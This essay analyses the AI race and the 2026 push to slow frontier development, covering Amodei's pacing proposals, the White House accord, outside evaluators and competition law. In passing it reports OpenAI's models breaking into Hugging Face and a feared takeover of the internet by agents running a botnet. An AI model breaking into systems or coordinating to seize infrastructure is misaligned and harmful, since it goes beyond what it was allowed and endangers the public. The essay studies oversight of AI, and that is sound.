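| Rivalry with China | American developers slow down when Chinese ones fall further behind |
| Belief that others will build it anyway | Developers keep pace but make little effort to be first |

The evidence so far gives some support to revenue as a motive. Spending on compute has kept growing fast, even though every lead has ended within about a year. If developers had been spending because they believed current leads were permanent, losing those leads should have slowed the spending. But this doesn't rule out that they believe leads will become permanent later, when AI does most of the research.

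Internal documents would be better evidence than public statements. Companies usually estimate what a large cluster or a release date is worth before committing to it. If an estimate included a large value for being first, apart from ordinary sales, and the company would otherwise have chosen a smaller cluster or a later date, that would show that belief in a lasting lead influenced the decision. The evidence would be stronger if the company changed its plans when it revised its estimate of how much its AI would speed up further AI research, while its sales forecast stayed the same.

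The American chip rule that took effect in November 2026 is a partial test of whether fear of China drives American developers to race. If the rule pushes Chinese developers further behind and American developers keep the same pace, that fear was probably not their main reason for hurrying.

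## The calls to slow down in autumn 2026

In the second half of 2026, the heads of the leading American developers said publicly that AI progress should slow down. Race models predict the least restraint when developers are nearly level, as OpenAI and Anthropic were at the time.

The calls began in June, when Anthropic suggested "a global coordination mechanism" for slowing or pausing AI. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the company meant it. In late July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research.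 Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI also signed it.

The signatories wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. But thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that they asked for a way to slow AI later, not for anyone to slow down now. This made the statement easy to sign, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. It may still have been useful. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, said it helped establish common knowledge that developers might need to coordinate. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of trust, firms may fail to stop because each suspects the other never will, so it helps somewhat if a rival's chief scientist signs.

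### Two resignations

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR. He wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety because "the cost of falling behind is too high".

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had worked on pre-training there and at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about dangers of AI development* (2026). *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had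 no plan yet.

The headlines suggest more than Coxon's account supports. He had been at Anthropic for only four months and said he had not seen it compromise safety to beat competitors (Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*). He was worried about what competitive pressure would do later. He said Anthropic felt compelled to race because it believed someone less careful would otherwise get there first (The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*). A company can believe this without thinking that the winner's lead would be permanent.

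### What Amodei proposed

Four days later, on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for developers to improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that the Hugging Face attack had shown what badly aligned agents could do together. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

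Amodei did not want to halt training. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on alignment. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about these dangers.

His plan has three steps:

- Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
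- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, letting evaluators in. This makes it possible to check whether a developer is slowing down, but it does not itself slow development.

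Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He was asking everyone to slow down together rather than offering to fall behind. A developer that valued its lead could want this whether or not it thought the lead would be permanent.

On China, Amodei proposed four levels of agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. He also wanted to widen the American lead through chip controls, better security and action against distillation. The article criticises this combination using a race model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the model's cases, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it. The follower stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, and cutting off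 its chips does not have the same effect. On this view, Amodei should have said more about sharing evidence of dangerous incidents with Beijing. But chip controls could still help, since a leader that is further ahead can pause for longer without being overtaken.

### How rivals and governments replied

The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind backed Amodei within 48 hours. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would also let in evaluators and had been discussing the pace of development for weeks. Elon Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Holding back releases would make misuse harder, but research feedback would continue and the real pace of development would be harder to see.

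The American and Chinese governments were less receptive. President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". Both men came closer to expressing a belief in a winner-take-all race than the developers did that month. China's state-run Global Times accused Amodei of trying to uphold American "monopolistic hegemony", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

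### Why competition law matters

Developers that agree to slow down together could break American competition law, chiefly the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to delay their next models, customers would have to wait for better products, and a court might treat the agreement as a cartel. Customers could then sue for three times their losses.

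A concern for safety is not a dependable defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, but the court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. According to The New Indian Express, he asked for an antitrust waiver so that developers could agree on limits to the rate of progress. A waiver would remove the legal risk, but a developer could still cheat or refuse to join. Amodei thought regulating all American frontier developers would be the most effective method, because it would also cover those unwilling to join.

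The law allows a company to slow down alone, and American courts generally do not treat merely following a competitor's example as illegal. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep a slow pace because each can see and respond to what the other does. A slowdown of this kind would therefore be legally safer than a negotiated one. Each firm would need to know how fast the other was going, but private talks about their plans could look like collusion. Published reports by outside evaluators could provide some of that information instead.

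Fear of lawsuits is thus a good explanation for why developers have no joint agreement, but a poor one for why a company doesn't slow down by itself.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The six executives were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

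Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes the four layers of control that each company promised:

| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models in training and use for dangerous abilities, poor alignment and unintended hacking |
| Internal team | Checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assesses independently whether the controls work |
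| Independent committee of the board | Receives the reports and oversees the repairs |

The four layers may help companies notice a failure like the one at OpenAI, but they concern how well a company supervises its models and don't limit how fast it improves them. The signatories promised to meet regularly to improve their standards and said it might make sense to turn the measures into law later.

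The accord provides no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* explains. Karpf's *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) makes a similar objection to Amodei's comparison between AI evaluators and bank supervisors, arguing that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish banks that don't. The accord also sets no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so a company could pass its own audit with weaker controls than its rivals have. Without a limit on speed, audits could even encourage developers to go somewhat faster, as they do in Gan's model.

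### Evaluators inside the companies

Both companies gave outside evaluators access. Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff had employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations that let it redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that neither company has provided the full access it promised, because both have intellectual property to protect. The redactions in METR's report on Anthropic support this complaint. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* questions the evaluators' independence. It reports that a co-founder of one of METR's funders now works at Anthropic, and that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as another evaluator.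 METR's past criticism of Anthropic is some reassurance, but a firm that depends on the developer for a contract of that size has more to lose by criticising it.

The evaluators' most important finding so far is METR's estimate that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace. The estimate cannot show whether the calls to slow down had any effect. The newest models in METR's data finished training between July and October, so most of the work on them came before Amodei's essay.

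### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic took its first substantial steps to slow its own research in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposed a law that would require risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast developers could improve their models. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the company had already postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety work, with more than 100 to follow. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay.

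Models have recently gained about 1.6 points every six weeks on Epoch AI's index. Anthropic's best public model was two points behind OpenAI's in September, so a six-week delay could nearly double the gap if OpenAI kept going. That would be a real sacrifice for a company so close to its rival. But Anthropic can use the chips for experiments or post-training during the delay, so its research may lose much less than six weeks. It also has unreleased models that are better than its public ones, which makes waiting safer.

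Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period for its models that advance the frontier, during which it will use them only for safety and alignment research. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for models that are much more capable than their predecessors, and to let a qualified agency extend it.

Suppose a developer trains a new model every 13 weeks, and each one makes research 20 per cent faster than the last. If the developer has to keep using the older model for the first 14 days, it loses less than 3 per cent of a quarter's research. If it has to wait 60 to 90 days, it loses 11 to 16 per cent. The same wait holds research back more when progress is faster. If new models arrived every month, a 60-day wait would keep researchers at least two generations behind the newest model. A waiting period would therefore do little to slow research at today's pace but could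 greatly slow an intelligence explosion, provided the developer obeyed it.

### What the other developers did

OpenAI paused work on GPT-6 Astra for security reasons in August, before Amodei's essay, but released the model in September, when the calls for a slowdown were at their height (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #81*, 2026). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, later reached the "high" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's own classification. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

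Anthropic released new models in the autumn too. Freedom Bunker reports that the company has since paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Developers can keep improving models they don't release, so release schedules aren't a good measure of the pace of research.

The companies kept buying chips, and Anthropic's spending on compute was still growing fast in the third quarter. Companies order chips long in advance, so these purchases are weak evidence of what they decided in September, but the chips will let them go faster if they change their minds.

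| Step | Status in early December | Direct effect on the pace of research |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Started, with limits on access or publication | None |
| White House accord | Signed but unenforceable | None |
| Delay to Anthropic's next model | Under way | Up to six weeks, or more if extended |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Adopted as an experiment | Probably a few per cent |
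| 60- to 90-day wait for every frontier developer | Proposed | None unless it becomes law |

No public measurement yet shows that the frontier as a whole has slowed.

Many of the people building the models are not satisfied with this. Axios reported in late November that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic feared their companies' strongest models were too unsafe to release. It found that some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back.

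### Measuring a speed limit

A common rule would need a way to measure speed. In 1963 the nuclear powers banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which they could not reliably detect from a distance. The New Indian Express uses this example to argue that Amodei's speed limit would be hard to verify, because a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering customers' questions. Evaluators inside American companies could tell the difference. China would have to let in inspectors as well, or find some other way to prove what its developers were doing.

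Inspectors would also need to know what to measure. On the podcast ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred pacing to a pause. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to compute caps, but he did not say what the thresholds should be. In his second essay he welcomed OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a step towards a common standard. But perplexity could miss much of what developers gain from post-training.

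Hours after that essay appeared, OpenAI published its own plan for limiting superintelligence. According to Diario TI, the plan relies on standards agreed between companies and gives government no specific role. Agreements on how fast to develop AI are most exposed to competition law when no government backs them.

### Fear, cheap talk and self-interest

If the leaders feared a catastrophe more than losing, they should make real sacrifices without waiting for their rivals. Anthropic's six-week delay and OpenAI's pause in August fit this, but both were short. Karpf notes that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone Anthropic's stock market listing. Investors do not seem to have punished the company for its caution, since its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after it announced the delay (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). Amodei still rejects a pause, partly because he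 does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, so his fear of losing to China evidently limits how far he will go.

A more cynical explanation is that developers give nothing up by calling for a slowdown when no common rule binds them. They would then praise restraint, accept audits and carry on at nearly full speed, even if they were sincerely afraid. This fits most of what happened between July and November, but it fits Anthropic's delay less well, unless Anthropic lost very little by it. Nobody has imposed a binding rule, so it is still unclear whether developers would obey one.

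Their lobbying is some evidence of whether they want one. Amodei wrote in November that federal law should set a minimum and let states go further. But Diario TI, citing TechCrunch, reports that a draft bill from Anthropic, revealed in October, would have overridden state laws. It also quotes Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI as saying the company's lobbying aims for minimal oversight. If the report is right, either Anthropic changed its mind between October and November or its chief executive's essays don't reliably reflect what it asks of legislators.

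Critics of the whole campaign think the leaders want rules to hold back the companies behind them. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that incumbents with many lawyers would write the rules and use them to keep newcomers out. The American Conservative says the result would be a cartel. If these critics are right, the rules should burden newcomers more than the leaders, and companies that are behind should oppose them.

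The evidence for this is mixed. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to frontier developers, so a start-up could ignore it until it got close to the frontier, though it might then find tests and evaluators harder to afford than larger developers would. A waiting period for models that are much more capable than their predecessors would bind the leader first and give others time to catch up. If rivals caught up as fast as they did with Mythos, they could close most of a lead in 60 to 90 days. This may be one reason Musk, whose company was behind, supported pacing. The critics are right about China, because Amodei says openly that he wants to hold Chinese developers back.

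Some critics think his proposals are too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

Anthropic's delay is also evidence about how long the company expects leads to last. A developer that was sure a six-week delay could put it permanently behind would be unlikely to accept one. Anthropic may think it can recover the lost time, or that its unreleased models give it a large enough lead. The next evidence should come in January, when the company has to decide whether to start training. Amodei has said it will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on security and alignment. An extension would be most informative if OpenAI or Google had just released a better model.
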